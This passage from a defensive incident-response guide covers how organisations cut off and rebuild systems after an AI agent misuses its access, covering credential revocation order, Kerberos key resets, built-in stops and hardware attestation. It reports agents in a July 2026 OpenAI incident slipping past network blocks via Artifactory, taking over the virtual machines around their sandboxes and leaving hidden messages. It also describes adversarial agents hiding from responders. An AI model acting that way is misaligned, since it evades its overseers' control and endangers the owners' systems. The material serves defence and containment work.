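A call-back might take five minutes, while a meeting might require a four-hour journey. Suppose a call-back lets through 5% of impostors and a meeting 0.1%. The table compares an employee who wants her own mailbox back with an administrator who wants to be able to create other administrators. The administrator's request comes during an attack, when impostors are more likely to call. The expected cost is the cost of waiting plus the average loss from impostors who get through.

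| | Own mailbox | Power to create administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | $50 an hour | $5,000 an hour |
| Chance that the caller is an impostor | 0.1% | 5% |
| Loss if an impostor gets in | $20,000 | $20 million |
| Expected cost with a call-back | $5 | $50,400 |
| Expected cost with a journey | $200 | $21,000 |

The journey costs 40 times as much as the call-back for the mailbox. But for the administrator, the journey is cheaper, though much slower, as long as waiting costs less than about $12,500 an hour.

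Having a colleague vouch for the administrator after the call-back may work better than either the call-back alone or a meeting in person. If the two checks together take half an hour, and the colleague catches 80% of the impostors who pass the call-back, the expected cost falls to $12,500. But if the colleague relies on voice and catches only 20%, the expected cost is $42,500, and meeting in person is again the better choice. An intruder who has studied the administrator's messages might also defeat both checks. It therefore seems prudent to still require a meeting before granting the highest rights, unless waiting is very expensive.

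If an agent is still at work and a $20 million loss builds up evenly over 13 hours, a four-hour journey to meet in person allows about $6 million of damage. In that case, the company should grant the request in two stages. After a call-back, the administrator can stop agents and disable accounts immediately, but she can't create administrators or replace signing keys until somebody has met her. An impostor could still use the limited power to cause a false emergency, but could not gain lasting control. NIST similarly reasons that failing to disable a compromised credential usually does more harm than disabling a sound one by mistake.

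The owners can also shorten the journey by authorising someone in each office, in advance, to check an administrator's face against a photograph and hand over a sealed key. The administrator may then have to travel for only half an hour. A company with forty offices might do this in only five, to limit the number of keys it has to guard.

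## Cutting off the compromised system and its credentials

Once the responders have proved who they are and someone with authority has ordered a stop, they have to remove the agent's access faster than the agent can restore it. The sequence also matters, because the agent may use one credential to replace one it has lost. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July but left other ways in, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

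### The order of work

| Step | Reason for doing it at this point |
|---|---|
| 1. Secure the responders' own access | The later steps may log everybody out, including the responders |
| 2. Isolate the network | Stolen credentials are useless to an intruder who can't reach the systems that accept them |
| 3. Stop issuing new credentials | Otherwise the list of credentials to revoke keeps growing |
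| 4. Replace the signing keys | An intruder with a copy of a key can make credentials without the login service |
| 5. Revoke the remaining tokens | Some tokens don't depend on the replaced keys |
| 6. Remove the intruder's accounts | Before step 5, a working administrator token could have recreated them |
| 7. Halt the intruder's programs | Before step 6, one of those accounts could have restarted them |
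| 8. Finish preserving the evidence | Rebuilding the machines will destroy anything that nobody has copied |

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a detailed sequence of this kind after Russian intelligence got into several federal agencies through SolarWinds' Orion, a network-monitoring program. *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* tells agencies to complete every step in the order listed. They disconnect from the internet, replace the master key of their login system, remove malicious software, check their network equipment, rebuild machines and change passwords. Most passwords are changed after the rebuilding, which makes sense because an intruder who controls a machine can read a new password as its user types it.

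Organisations often carry out eviction steps in the wrong order, according to a CISA official quoted by MeriTalk. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced a web application that builds an eviction plan by matching countermeasures from a database to what the intruder has done.

The first step is to cut the compromised system off from the responders' plans as well as their accounts. CISA (2021) told agencies to keep all communication and documentation about the recovery off the compromised systems. Responders should also log in once with their emergency credentials before they switch anything off, in case those credentials depend on the service they are about to stop.

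Responders should isolate the network at the routers or through the cloud provider, because an agent with administrator rights can change a firewall on its own machine. CISA recommends blocking everything and then allowing only connections with a documented need. An agent can still get out through an allowed connection. OpenAI reported that on 9 July its network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got out through Artifactory.

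Isolation is also disruptive. CISA's *SolarWinds and AD/M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders* warned that the network would be offline for several days, which SecurityWeek put at three to five. Before starting, an organisation has to find out which critical services would fail without a connection.

CISA designed this order of steps to deal with human spies working from outside, who lose contact with the machines they control when the network goes down. An AI agent may be running on the owners' computers, where it would still have everything it has stolen. The responders should therefore pause the machines it runs on when they isolate the network, and leave the permanent halt until step 7. Many systems automatically restart a program that stops, so killing the agent's program early may achieve nothing.

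Pausing a virtual machine also protects evidence, because it can preserve memory contents that would be lost if the machine lost power. CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), written with the agencies of four other countries, puts evidence collection before any repair. Evidence collection comes last in the table only because it takes longest to finish. The responders should copy logs and memory before each step that might destroy them, and store the copies where none of the agent's credentials work.

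Responders need to know which credentials are at risk before they can revoke them. CISA treats every credential seen on a compromised machine as exposed, and every system later reached from those accounts as compromised. If one server holds three credentials, and each opens four more machines that hold three credentials each, the first round adds 12 machines to the list of compromised systems and the second adds 144. In practice many of these would be the same machines, but replacing every credential may still be quicker than tracing which ones were exposed. The Cloud Security Alliance includes mass replacement of credentials in the response that worked at Hugging Face.

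Some machines, such as the laptops of employees on holiday, will be off during the response. CISA advises keeping any that connect later on a small isolated network until responders have checked them.

### The race between revoking and issuing

Suppose an agent holds 1,000 tokens and obtains another every five seconds, while the responders revoke ten a second. Revoking the original 1,000 takes 100 seconds, and by then the agent has 20 new ones. If the responders first stop the login service from issuing tokens, revoking the 1,000 leaves the agent with none. Even if stopping the service takes a minute, the agent gains only 12 more tokens to revoke.

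The responders could leave the service running and revoke new tokens as they appear. They would catch up after about 102 seconds if they could see each new token immediately. But if they took ten minutes to find each one, the agent would always have about 120 working tokens. The problem is worse if the agent can use tokens to create other tokens. If it uses every token to create another one every five seconds, a single missed token becomes more than a million in 100 seconds, unless the service limits how many it issues.

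Stopping the service also prevents anyone from logging in, and people already at work lose access as their tokens expire. If the responders are sure which accounts the agent is using, they can refuse new tokens to those accounts alone. When the agent can create administrator accounts, they can't be sure, and a complete stop is safer.

Neither measure affects an agent that has stolen the signing key.

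### Why a new password is not enough

A password matters only at login, so a token issued before a password change may keep working afterwards. An intruder with the signing key can also create new tokens after the change, with later expiry dates.

To shut out such an intruder, the owners create a new key on a machine they trust, then tell every service to accept it and reject the old one. Rejecting the old key can invalidate every token made with it at once, including forged tokens that nobody has recorded. In a planned replacement, services usually accept both keys for a while so that nobody loses access, but in an emergency the intruder can use that overlap too.

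Responders can also easily miss a service. If a company has 200 services and each has a 99% chance of receiving the instruction to reject the old key, the chance that all of them receive it is only about 13%. Responders should therefore try a token signed with the old key on every service and confirm that each one rejects it.

Windows networks are a well-documented example. Many companies keep their accounts in Microsoft's Active Directory, which uses a login system called Kerberos. When an employee logs in, a server called a domain controller issues a ticket, which the employee's computer presents to use files, printers and other services. The domain controller encrypts the ticket with a key derived from the password of a special account named krbtgt. A thief who copies that key can forge a ticket in anyone's name, known as a "golden ticket", and changing all the employees' passwords won't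 invalidate it.

Microsoft's *Reset the krbtgt password* gives the remedy.

1. An administrator resets the account's password. It doesn't matter what he types, because the system generates a strong password of its own.
2. The new password spreads to all the domain controllers. A script from Microsoft can check that every writable one has received it.
3. The administrator waits at least 10 hours, or longer if the company has extended the maximum lifetime of its tickets.
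4. He resets the password a second time and checks again.

One reset isn't enough because the domain remembers two passwords.

| Stage | Passwords that work | A ticket forged with the stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| After the theft | Stolen password and the one before it | Accepted |
| After the first reset | New password A and the stolen password | Accepted |
| After the second reset | New passwords B and A | Rejected |

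A ticket lasts at most 10 hours by default. By the second reset, employees' old tickets have expired and their computers have obtained new ones, so few people notice the change. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) also calls for a 10-hour wait between resets, but to give the new password time to reach every domain controller in a large network.

The forged tickets keep working during the wait. If a $20 million loss built up evenly over 13 hours, ten more hours would add about $15 million. The security consultancy FRSecure describes a faster method, resetting the password twice in quick succession, before the first change has spread. This invalidates every ticket at once, but the domain controllers may stop agreeing with one another, and staff have to restart application servers, which destroys evidence in their memory. FRSecure's *KRBTGT Password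 Reset Guide* advises against ever using this method.

A possible middle course is for the administrator to make the second reset as soon as the script confirms that the first has reached every domain controller. Many people would lose their logins, but the domain controllers should stay in sync. Shaikh and Garg, two Microsoft engineers, say that the 10-hour gap reduces disruption but may bring no security benefit, which suggests that an early second reset would be no less secure. It contradicts Microsoft's written procedure, so it is best reserved for cases where the responders can neither isolate the network nor pause the agent.

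Waiting between the two resets is dangerous if the intruder still controls a domain controller, because he can copy password A after the first reset and A will still work after the second. Shaikh and Garg advise closing every back door before resetting anything, and they warn that an attacker who got the key once may easily get it again. CISA puts the reset before the removal of malicious software, but the agencies following its instructions have already disconnected from the internet, so a spy outside cannot fetch the new password. An AI agent running inside the network could still fetch it, so in that case it is safer to follow Shaikh and Garg.

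The double reset can cause an outage. Programs all request new tickets from the domain controllers at the same time, which may overload them, and some computers that don't run Windows can't get a new ticket until the old one expires. CISA adds that if a company has never changed this password, its domain controllers may stop copying changes to each other properly after the reset, because the old key uses outdated encryption. The company may also have more than one such key, because read-only domain controllers and the link between Active Directory and Microsoft's cloud have their own krbtgt accounts.

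### Acting at once or waiting

Deleting a suspicious account as soon as it is found is the kind of reaction that CISA and its foreign partners list among common mistakes. Losing the account alerts the intruder, who probably has others and may then hide his tracks, create new credentials, forge tickets or set off ransomware. Blocking an internet address he uses has a similar drawback, because he can easily move to another and the responders lose sight of him.

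Waiting lets responders find more of the intruder's ways in and close them together. Suppose that evicting the intruder today has a 40% chance of complete success, that another day's investigation would raise this to 80%, and that a failed attempt costs $2 million. The extra day is then worth 0.4 × $2 million, or $800,000. If the intruder is a spy reading the company's email, and this costs the company $50,000 a day, responders should wait. CISA noted that the SolarWinds intruders might have had access for months, so one more day would often have made little difference.

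If an agent does $20 million of damage over 13 hours, waiting costs about $1.5 million an hour. The responders would have to learn the same amount in about half an hour for the delay to be worthwhile.

An AI agent that is misusing its permissions by mistake may not hide when responders remove an account, though it may look for another way to finish its task. An adversarial agent is more likely to hide, as a human spy would, and can act faster. Since responders often won't know which kind they are facing, disconnecting the whole affected network and pausing its machines at the same time is better than taking a series of more precise steps. This will certainly alert the agent, but it will have little opportunity to respond.

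If the responders decide to wait, they need to agree beforehand on what would make them stop waiting, such as an attempt to read the signing key or the secret store. While they wait, they can copy evidence, prepare the new keys and reduce the rights of the affected accounts, which CISA suggests as a way to contain an intruder without alerting him.

### Stops built in advance

Responders can act faster if the switch they need already exists. Google had one during an outage on 12 June 2025. Ventrata, a Google customer whose checkout pages and payments were failing at the time, reproduces Google's report on the outage in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

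The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google had added a new kind of quota check and a "red button" to turn it off. The new code contained a bug that had no effect until a policy with blank fields reached it. On 12 June, Google entered such a policy, which spread worldwide within seconds, and Service Control began crashing everywhere.

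| Time from the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were working on the incident |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The red button was ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The rollout was complete and services were recovering |
| Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes | The last large region, in the central United States, had recovered |

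The button worked because it turned off only the faulty check, so the engineers had little reason to hesitate before using it. Even though it already existed, it took 40 minutes to take effect in every region, and an agent could do a lot of damage in that time. The engineers also didn't have to deal with anything trying to reverse the change, as an agent might.

The restart caused the longest delay. In the largest regions, all the copies of Service Control started together and overloaded the database they relied on. Google had to start them gradually, and it plans to make programs wait for random, increasing intervals before retrying. A company that has just replaced a signing key should expect a similar surge, because all its programs will request new tokens at once.

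Google's status page was also down, so customers waited about an hour for the first report. Some had no warning from their own monitoring either, because it ran on Google Cloud.

Google also plans to make Service Control fail open, so that requests go through if a check breaks. Failing open is reasonable for a quota check, where the worst result may be that a customer uses too much for an hour. It would be a mistake for a permission check, because an intruder could get in by crashing the check.

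A stop meant for an agent must also be one that the agent can't interfere with. Programs usually run in layers. An agent's sandbox is inside a virtual machine, which runs on a physical computer, which depends on a network and a power supply. The responders should give the stop order from a layer that the agent doesn't control. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. The agents could then have disabled a stop command running inside those machines, but the computer underneath could still have switched the machines off.

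The credentials for the outer layer must also be out of the agent's reach. If it has stolen the company's cloud administrator account, it can restart whatever the responders shut down. A company that rents its computers could arrange in advance for its provider to suspend the whole account when a named person telephones.

### Permission that lapses unless renewed

Revocation, like every stop described so far, depends on an order reaching the right machine. NHIMG, an industry site on the identities of software and AI agents, explains that a system with an outdated revocation list may keep accepting a revoked certificate. If a system can't reach the list at all, it may accept everything, reject everything or rely on an old answer, depending on its configuration.

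The alternative is to grant permission that expires. The owners can then stop the agent without reaching it, by not renewing its permission. The simplest version is a short-lived token, which a program might renew halfway through the token's life.

| Token lifetime | Access ends this long after renewals stop | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 to 5 minutes | 67 |
| 1 hour | 30 to 60 minutes | 5.6 |
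| 24 hours | 12 to 24 hours | 0.2 |

The middle column applies to legitimate programs as well as to agents. With five-minute tokens, a breakdown in the renewal service halts the whole company within five minutes, while 24-hour tokens would outlast a breakdown as long as Google's. No single lifetime both cuts off agents quickly and tolerates outages, so the owners should set it separately for each use. An experimental agent's tokens can last five minutes, and those of a hospital's records system perhaps a day. Short lifetimes don't protect against a stolen signing key, because the thief chooses the expiry date. Each service can refuse tokens that last longer than any the company issues, but the thief can still keep making short-lived ones.

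A dead-man timer ends an agent's run unless a person keeps renewing it. The name comes from the control that stops a train if the driver collapses and lets go. The timer has to be on a machine that the agent can't alter. If the person forgets to renew it, the run stops unnecessarily. A person who has to renew it six times a day and misses 1% of renewals has an 84% chance of causing at least one such stop in a 30-day run. If the timer alerts a second, equally reliable person before it stops the run, the chance falls to about 2%.

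*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes building a similar limit into the processors that run AI. Each chip would have an "operating licence" that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, and a security module on the chip would stop it from working if the licence expired. CNAS mainly wanted to enforce export controls, for example by disabling chips that a smuggler had sold abroad, though Axios presents the proposal as a possible kill switch for AI. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate protection against tampering.

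*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger design. It uses a dead-man mechanism because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks instead of one security module, and each block would control a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or routing data.

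1. When the chip is switched on, the block's allowance is zero and it refuses to work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out to whoever grants licences.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit, and the block stops when none are left.

This is a form of challenge and response, so an old licence can't be reused. The chip holds only the public key, so a thief who takes it apart won't find the secret key needed to make licences. To unlock the chip, he would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of a large AI chip. Nobody has yet shown that such a chip would resist a determined government, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible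 AI Development* (2025) still describes protection against tampering as an open problem.

A chip licence would be too slow for most of the emergencies considered here. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop legitimate work. An agent that does its damage in 13 hours would finish long before the licence ran out. The licence also covers a set number of operations rather than hours, so it would last ten times as long on a chip running at a tenth of its normal speed. Because it applies to the whole chip, letting it lapse would stop every other program there too. Licences are better suited to chips that their owners have lost altogether, whether to thieves or to an agent that has copied itself onto somebody else's computers.

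The outage risks are correspondingly large. Destroying every copy of the authoriser's key would stop the chips permanently, and anyone who stole the key could license any chip that accepts it. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using a threshold scheme for the key, and giving different batches of chips different keys. For a long network failure, he suggests sending licences by satellite or carrying them to the data centre on a storage device. Longer licences would not help after a power cut, because a chip's allowance returns to zero when it restarts. If a data centre lost its power and its outside connection together, it could not use its thousands of working chips, even after power returned, until somebody brought new licences.

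## Rebuilding from hardware and copies that can be trusted

After responders cut off an agent, they still have the machines it controlled. An agent with administrator access could have altered any program on a machine, including those that list the machine's accounts, scan for malicious software and write logs. A clean scan may therefore mean either that the machine is clean or that the agent changed the scanner. A second scanner on the same machine has the same problem.

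BlackLotus, a malicious program that took control of Windows computers as they started up, bypassed Secure Boot, a protection against such programs. According to NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), affected machines still indicated that Secure Boot was active and enforcing its rules.

Responders have to start with something the agent could not have changed, then use each layer to check or install the one above it.

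| Layer | How to restore trust in it | The risk of skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Go to the machine and unplug it from the network | A remote session may pass through software the agent controls |
| Root of trust | Rely on a component the agent could not alter, or replace the machine | Nothing reliable is left to check the firmware |
| Firmware | Reinstall a signed version from the maker | It can alter the operating system at every start |
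| Operating system | Erase the disk and install a clean copy | It can record administrators' passwords |
| Login service | Rebuild it with new signing keys and a checked list of accounts | The agent can log in to every rebuilt machine |
| Everything else | Reinstall the programs and restore checked data | The agent's own files may return |

How much of the machine responders need to rebuild depends on the rights the agent had. If it only misused an ordinary account, they have little reason to replace the firmware. An agent with administrator rights could have rewritten the firmware of a poorly protected machine, so responders should at least check it. If they have no reliable way to do so, buying a new machine may be cheaper than investigating the old one.

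### The root of trust and the firmware

A root of trust is the component, usually hardware, that people assume is correct when they check the rest of the system. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft for NIST, explains that people have to trust it partly because "its misbehavior cannot be detected". To protect it, manufacturers either make it unchangeable or have the machine verify every change. An agent can't tamper with an unchangeable root of trust, but the manufacturer can't fix its bugs either.

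One root of trust may not be enough, because a computer can contain tens or hundreds of small processors with their own firmware. A hard disk's controller, for example, may need its own root of trust. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) notes that owners may rarely or never update a device's firmware.

The guidelines cover protection, detection and recovery. For protection, a device should accept new firmware only if it carries a valid signature, usually the maker's. The signature proves that the firmware is authentic, but the owner should also authorise its installation. Otherwise an agent could install a genuine old version with a known flaw, so the device should also refuse to return to an earlier version without authorisation. Signatures no longer prove authenticity if somebody has stolen the maker's signing key.

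To detect corruption, the device checks its firmware before running it. The code that does the check has to survive a successful attack on the firmware, or the attacker could disable the check as well.

To recover, the device fetches an authentic copy from protected storage or another machine and verifies the signature before installing it. Regenscheid adds that a device must not rely on its stored policies to repair the settings that contain them, because that would be another circular dependency. He also warns that a recovery policy may specify the version the attacker defeated, in which case the attack and the recovery could repeat indefinitely.

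Some devices let a person replace the firmware without the usual signature check by pressing a button or moving a small connector on the circuit board. Regenscheid requires proof of physical presence that malicious software can't imitate, so a command from a remote console doesn't count. This is a good defence against an AI agent, but a dishonest technician could easily get past it, so such machines need to be kept in a locked room.

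The draft allows a device to treat its settings as "known good" if it has restarted successfully with them. This test seems too lenient, because an agent that wants to keep its access will choose settings that let the machine restart.

### Secure boot

Secure boot restricts which programs can run while a computer starts. On most modern computers it works as follows.

1. The firmware starts the basic hardware.
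2. Before running another program, the firmware compares it with a deny list of untrusted signers and programs. A match blocks the program.
3. If there is no match, the firmware looks for the program or its signer on an allow list. A match lets the program run, and anything unknown stays blocked.
4. The firmware checks the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, in the same way.
5. The bootloader usually checks the core of the operating system before starting it.

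Changes to either list need a signature from an approved key, so administrator rights alone don't let an agent add its own program. But the NSA describes a failure called PKFail, in which manufacturers shipped computers with test keys still installed. Some of the matching secret keys had become public, and intruders could use them to bypass the checks.

When it works, secure boot ensures that each program it checked was on the allow list, but an allowed program can still have flaws. BlackLotus exploited a flaw in Microsoft's bootloader, and on many machines the deny list had too little memory to hold all the flawed versions. Some computers also skip part of the checking to start faster. Secure boot also can't prove its state to another machine, which the next two mechanisms are meant to do.

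### Measured boot and remote attestation

Measured boot records which programs ran during startup but doesn't block any of them. Each program takes a fingerprint of the next one before starting it and sends the fingerprint to a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip combines the fingerprints into one number, which it stores in a register.

Suppose the register starts at 0. For each fingerprint, the chip multiplies the register by 10, adds the fingerprint, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. An agent has altered the bootloader on the second machine below, so the bootloader's fingerprint is 46 instead of 45.

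| Program | Fingerprint, clean machine | Register | Fingerprint, altered machine | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Bootloader | 45 | 68 | 46 | 69 |
| Operating system | 7 | 8 | 7 | 18 |

The altered bootloader can't erase its own fingerprint, because the firmware recorded it before the bootloader ran. Later programs can only add to the register. In this small example, the agent could return the register from 18 to 8 by adding a program with the fingerprint 22. A real chip uses a cryptographic hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a program.

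The register is useful only if someone outside the machine can read it reliably. *RFC 9334*, from the IETF, a body that writes many internet standards, describes the roles in remote attestation, by which one machine proves its state to another. Remote attestation can use a TPM.

1. A verifier on a separate, trusted machine sends a fresh random number.
2. The TPM signs that number and the register's value with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
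3. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the register with the value a clean machine would have.
4. The verifier sends its conclusion to whichever service has to decide whether to deal with the machine.

The random number prevents an agent from replaying an earlier answer. The service making the decision might be a bank's system that rejects transactions from machines in an unknown state or, after a compromise, a rebuilt login service that rejects connections from machines nobody has repaired.

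Attestation proves which programs the machine measured as it started, assuming the chip and the first program to run are sound. It doesn't prove those programs were free of flaws, or that nothing has gone wrong since. Accounts and data usually aren't measured, so a machine with an extra administrator account can pass. OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory could also have passed attestation, because the flaws were in the genuine program.

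The owners also need to record in advance the expected register values and which chip belongs to which machine. Without the second record, a compromised machine could pass the verifier's question to a clean one and return its answer. NIST describes a related check in which the buyer of a computer compares its components with the maker's record when it arrives, and can repeat the comparison while the computer is in use.

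The NSA warns administrators not to assume that secure boot is on just because a machine has a TPM or an encrypted disk. Each can work without the others, so responders have to check them separately.

### Management processors

Many servers contain a small second computer called a baseboard management controller. CISA (2023) explains that these controllers run separately from the operating system and allow remote control even when the server is shut down. An administrator can typically use one to turn on the server, watch its screen and install a new operating system without visiting the building. If the controllers have their own network, they can provide an out-of-band channel to machines that won't start.

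Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) also give an intruder a second way in. Neal Ziring, technical director of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, warned that an intruder can use a controller's firmware to control a critical server while bypassing ordinary security tools. Erasing the server's disk doesn't remove this access, and the intruder may be able to tamper with the new operating system as soon as responders install it. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* adds that management software lets administrators manage many servers at once, so an agent that took control of it might reach all of them.

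CISA found that organisations often neglect the controllers' passwords, firmware updates and network separation. The controllers should have credentials that don't depend on the company's login service, and a network that ordinary servers can't reach. An owner could also leave that network unplugged until someone needs it, but that person would then have to go to the data centre to connect it.

Responders should check the controllers before using them to rebuild anything else. They can reinstall a controller's firmware in person at the machine, change its password and only then work remotely. This matters especially on machines where the controller carries the signal from a physical button to other components, which Regenscheid allows, because an agent inside the controller might be able to fake the button press.

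### CrowdStrike as a test of scale

In July 2024, thousands of organisations had to repair their computers at the same time after the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Nobody had attacked the computers, and repairing them meant deleting one faulty file.

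Reaching that file was the hard part. Fortune (2024) describes a New York law firm that could normally send a supplier's correction to thousands of computers in a day, but couldn't while the computers were frozen. Some machines recovered without a technician. Stanford University IT told users in *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* that a computer might download the correction if they restarted it up to 15 or 20 times. For the others, Microsoft's *KB5042429* (2024) explained how to repair each machine from a USB drive.

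1. A technician makes the USB drive on a working computer.
2. At the affected machine, the technician inserts the drive, restarts the machine and chooses to start from the drive.
3. If the disk is encrypted, the technician types its recovery key.
4. The tool on the drive makes the repair, and the technician restarts the machine normally.

Each machine has its own 48-digit recovery key. Journal of AHIMA, a publication for people who manage health records, describes an organisation with tens of thousands of locked machines, where staff typed in these keys before moving to a simpler method with USB drives. Some of the organisation's remote workers had no access until the following week.

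Estimates of the repair time per machine ranged from five to 20 minutes. Technical experts put the average at 15 minutes, according to Dark Reading. Healthcare Brew (2024) reported 15 to 20 minutes at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group. The Star's *A medical drama unfolded at US hospital, and IT staff were the heroes* (2024) gives five to eight minutes at Duke's hospitals, which had well over 100 people making repairs. The table applies these figures to a company with 10,000 affected machines.

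| Time per machine | Total labour | Time for 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 833 hours | 8 hours |
| 15 minutes | 2,500 hours | 25 hours |
| 20 minutes | 3,333 hours | 33 hours |

At 15 minutes per machine, 100 people would need about three eight-hour shifts, not counting travel or finding recovery keys. Ten technicians would need more than six working weeks. Duke repaired critical machines first and aimed to get half the machines in every unit working. That uses the first few hours better than finishing one department at a time.

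The recovery keys for encrypted disks can create another circular dependency. CrowdStrike's *BitLocker recovery in Microsoft environments using BigFix* (2024) tells administrators to look for a missing key in Active Directory. If the computers that hold the directory are encrypted too and won't start, administrators can't get the keys from it. The owners should therefore keep an offline copy of the keys and guard it as carefully as the emergency accounts, because a thief could use it to unlock every disk.

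Recovering from a compromise would usually take longer. The agent may have changed more than one file, so responders would have to erase and reinstall each machine. If each machine takes an hour but needs only 15 minutes of attention, and each technician can look after four at once, 10,000 machines would require 2,500 hours of labour. Microsoft also offers a way to start machines over the network, without USB drives. After a compromise, the server providing that service must be newly built too, or it may distribute the agent's software with the repair.

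### Choosing a backup

The CrowdStrike outage had a known starting time. McKinsey's *What should you be asking your team after the CrowdStrike outage?* explains that companies could restore their cloud machines from a snapshot (a saved copy of the disk) made before 04:09 UTC. After a compromise, responders know when they found the first trace of the agent, but the agent may have arrived much earlier.

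In the July 2026 incident, for example, agents became administrators of Artifactory on 26 June but had been leaving messages there since late May. A copy from 25 June would have contained no accounts from the later break-in but might have contained the messages. OpenAI rebuilt the service instead of restoring such a copy.

An older backup is safer but loses more work. Suppose the first known trace of the compromise is ten days old, each day of lost data costs $50,000 to replace, and restoring a compromised backup costs $20 million. The chances in the table are the responders' estimates.

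| Backup made before the first trace | Chance it is compromised | Average loss from compromise | Cost of lost data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | $10 million | $0.55 million | $10.55 million |
| 7 days | 20% | $4 million | $0.85 million | $4.85 million |
| 30 days | 5% | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| 90 days | 1% | $0.2 million | $5 million | $5.2 million |

The 30-day backup is the best of the four. The estimates will be rough, but responders can improve on guesses by using an isolated machine to check successive backups for the agent's accounts, programs and settings. Finding none in the 30-day copy doesn't prove that it is clean, since responders can search only for what they know about.

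The owners can often keep some of the newer data by treating programs and data differently. They reinstall programs from the original supplier, take settings and account lists from the old backup, and copy recent records from a newer backup after checking them. A list of customer orders is less dangerous than a program, but an agent may have altered it. Comparing the list with records held elsewhere, such as bank statements, can reveal changes. The owners treat files that contain an AI agent's instructions or memory like programs, because restoring those files may restore the agent's behaviour.

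People may have to re-enter whatever the owners can't copy safely. After the CrowdStrike outage, clinicians at Mass General Brigham had to type in everything they had written on paper that day, and the notes often didn't match the layout of the electronic records. The hospital group now plans to print forms that resemble the screens.

Restoring an old backup may also bring back accounts of people who have since left, passwords the company has replaced, and the flaw through which the agent got in. Responders should fix these before reconnecting the system. A restored login service also contains its old signing keys, and responders have to replace any that the agent may have stolen.

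Rebuilding from backups doesn't work if the agent could alter them. Regenscheid asks that backup copies of a device's settings have at least as much protection as the originals, and preferably more. For a whole company, that means keeping some copies offline or on storage that no administrator can overwrite for a fixed period. That period has to be longer than an intruder might go unnoticed. If the company deletes copies after 30 days and finds an agent that arrived 40 days ago, all its backups may be compromised.

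### Returning to service

Two people should approve restarting an important system. One is responsible for security, did not lead the repair, and confirms that the evidence is good enough. The other runs the service and accepts the lost data and the remaining risk. Neither should have a project waiting for the restart.

The evidence should cover each way the agent could return. Testers repeat the original attack and variations of it on the rebuilt system. Someone compares the list of administrators with a paper list, tries an old token on every service, and checks the attestation results from a machine outside the system. Regenscheid recommends keeping a log of each recovery that includes who authorised it and when. Responders should keep a copy of the log where a returning agent can't alter it.

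A quiet period is also evidence that the agent is gone, but it is often weaker than it looks. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an agent still has a way in, and that responders would notice it on 20% of the days it remained. After ten days without a sign, the chance falls to about 4%. But if the agent hides so well that responders would notice it on only 2% of days, even 20 quiet days reduce the chance only to 22%. Waiting is less useful against an agent that is hiding, so the owners then need to rely more on how thoroughly they rebuilt.

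Returning systems to service in stages can also limit the damage from a mistake. A repaired service might first run without internet access, then serve a few users, and regain its connections to other systems last. Each stage needs its own approval and a way to go back to the previous one.

Before closing the emergency, the responders withdraw the temporary permissions and replace the emergency credentials they used.

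| What they used | Why it is no longer safe | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Password of a break-glass account | People have read it and typed it | A new password, sealed in the safe |
| Hardware key | It has left the safe, and may have been out of sight | A new key, with the old one removed from the account |
| Spoken code word | Anyone on the line could have heard it | A new word or the next page of a one-time list |
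| Sealed code | Someone has opened the envelope | A new code in a new envelope |
| Shares of a divided key | The whole key existed on one machine | A new key and new shares |
| Disk recovery key | A technician has seen it | A new recovery key for that disk |

The responders should create a new key rather than new shares of the old one, because someone who copied the whole key doesn't need any shares. They should also replace hardware keys, which are less exposed than passwords but take little work to replace compared with the rest of the recovery. Finally, they should check the emergency accounts for login methods added while those accounts were in use.

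The order in which the owners replace credentials matters, because a second emergency may begin before they have closed the first. They should create the new credentials on a clean machine, test them in a short drill, and then immediately disable the old ones. If they have reason to think an intruder has an old credential, they should disable it at once and rely on the second emergency account until the replacement is ready.

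## How emergency access is misused by insiders, intruders and AI agents

Replacing the emergency credentials after an incident protects the owners from anyone who saw them in use, but not from misuse when there is no emergency. Employees may take the emergency route because it is quicker than asking for permission. An intruder may steal a credential, or invent an emergency so that the owners let him in. Someone who wants to do damage without getting in may send a false stop order to shut down a healthy system.

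### Routine use in Norwegian hospitals

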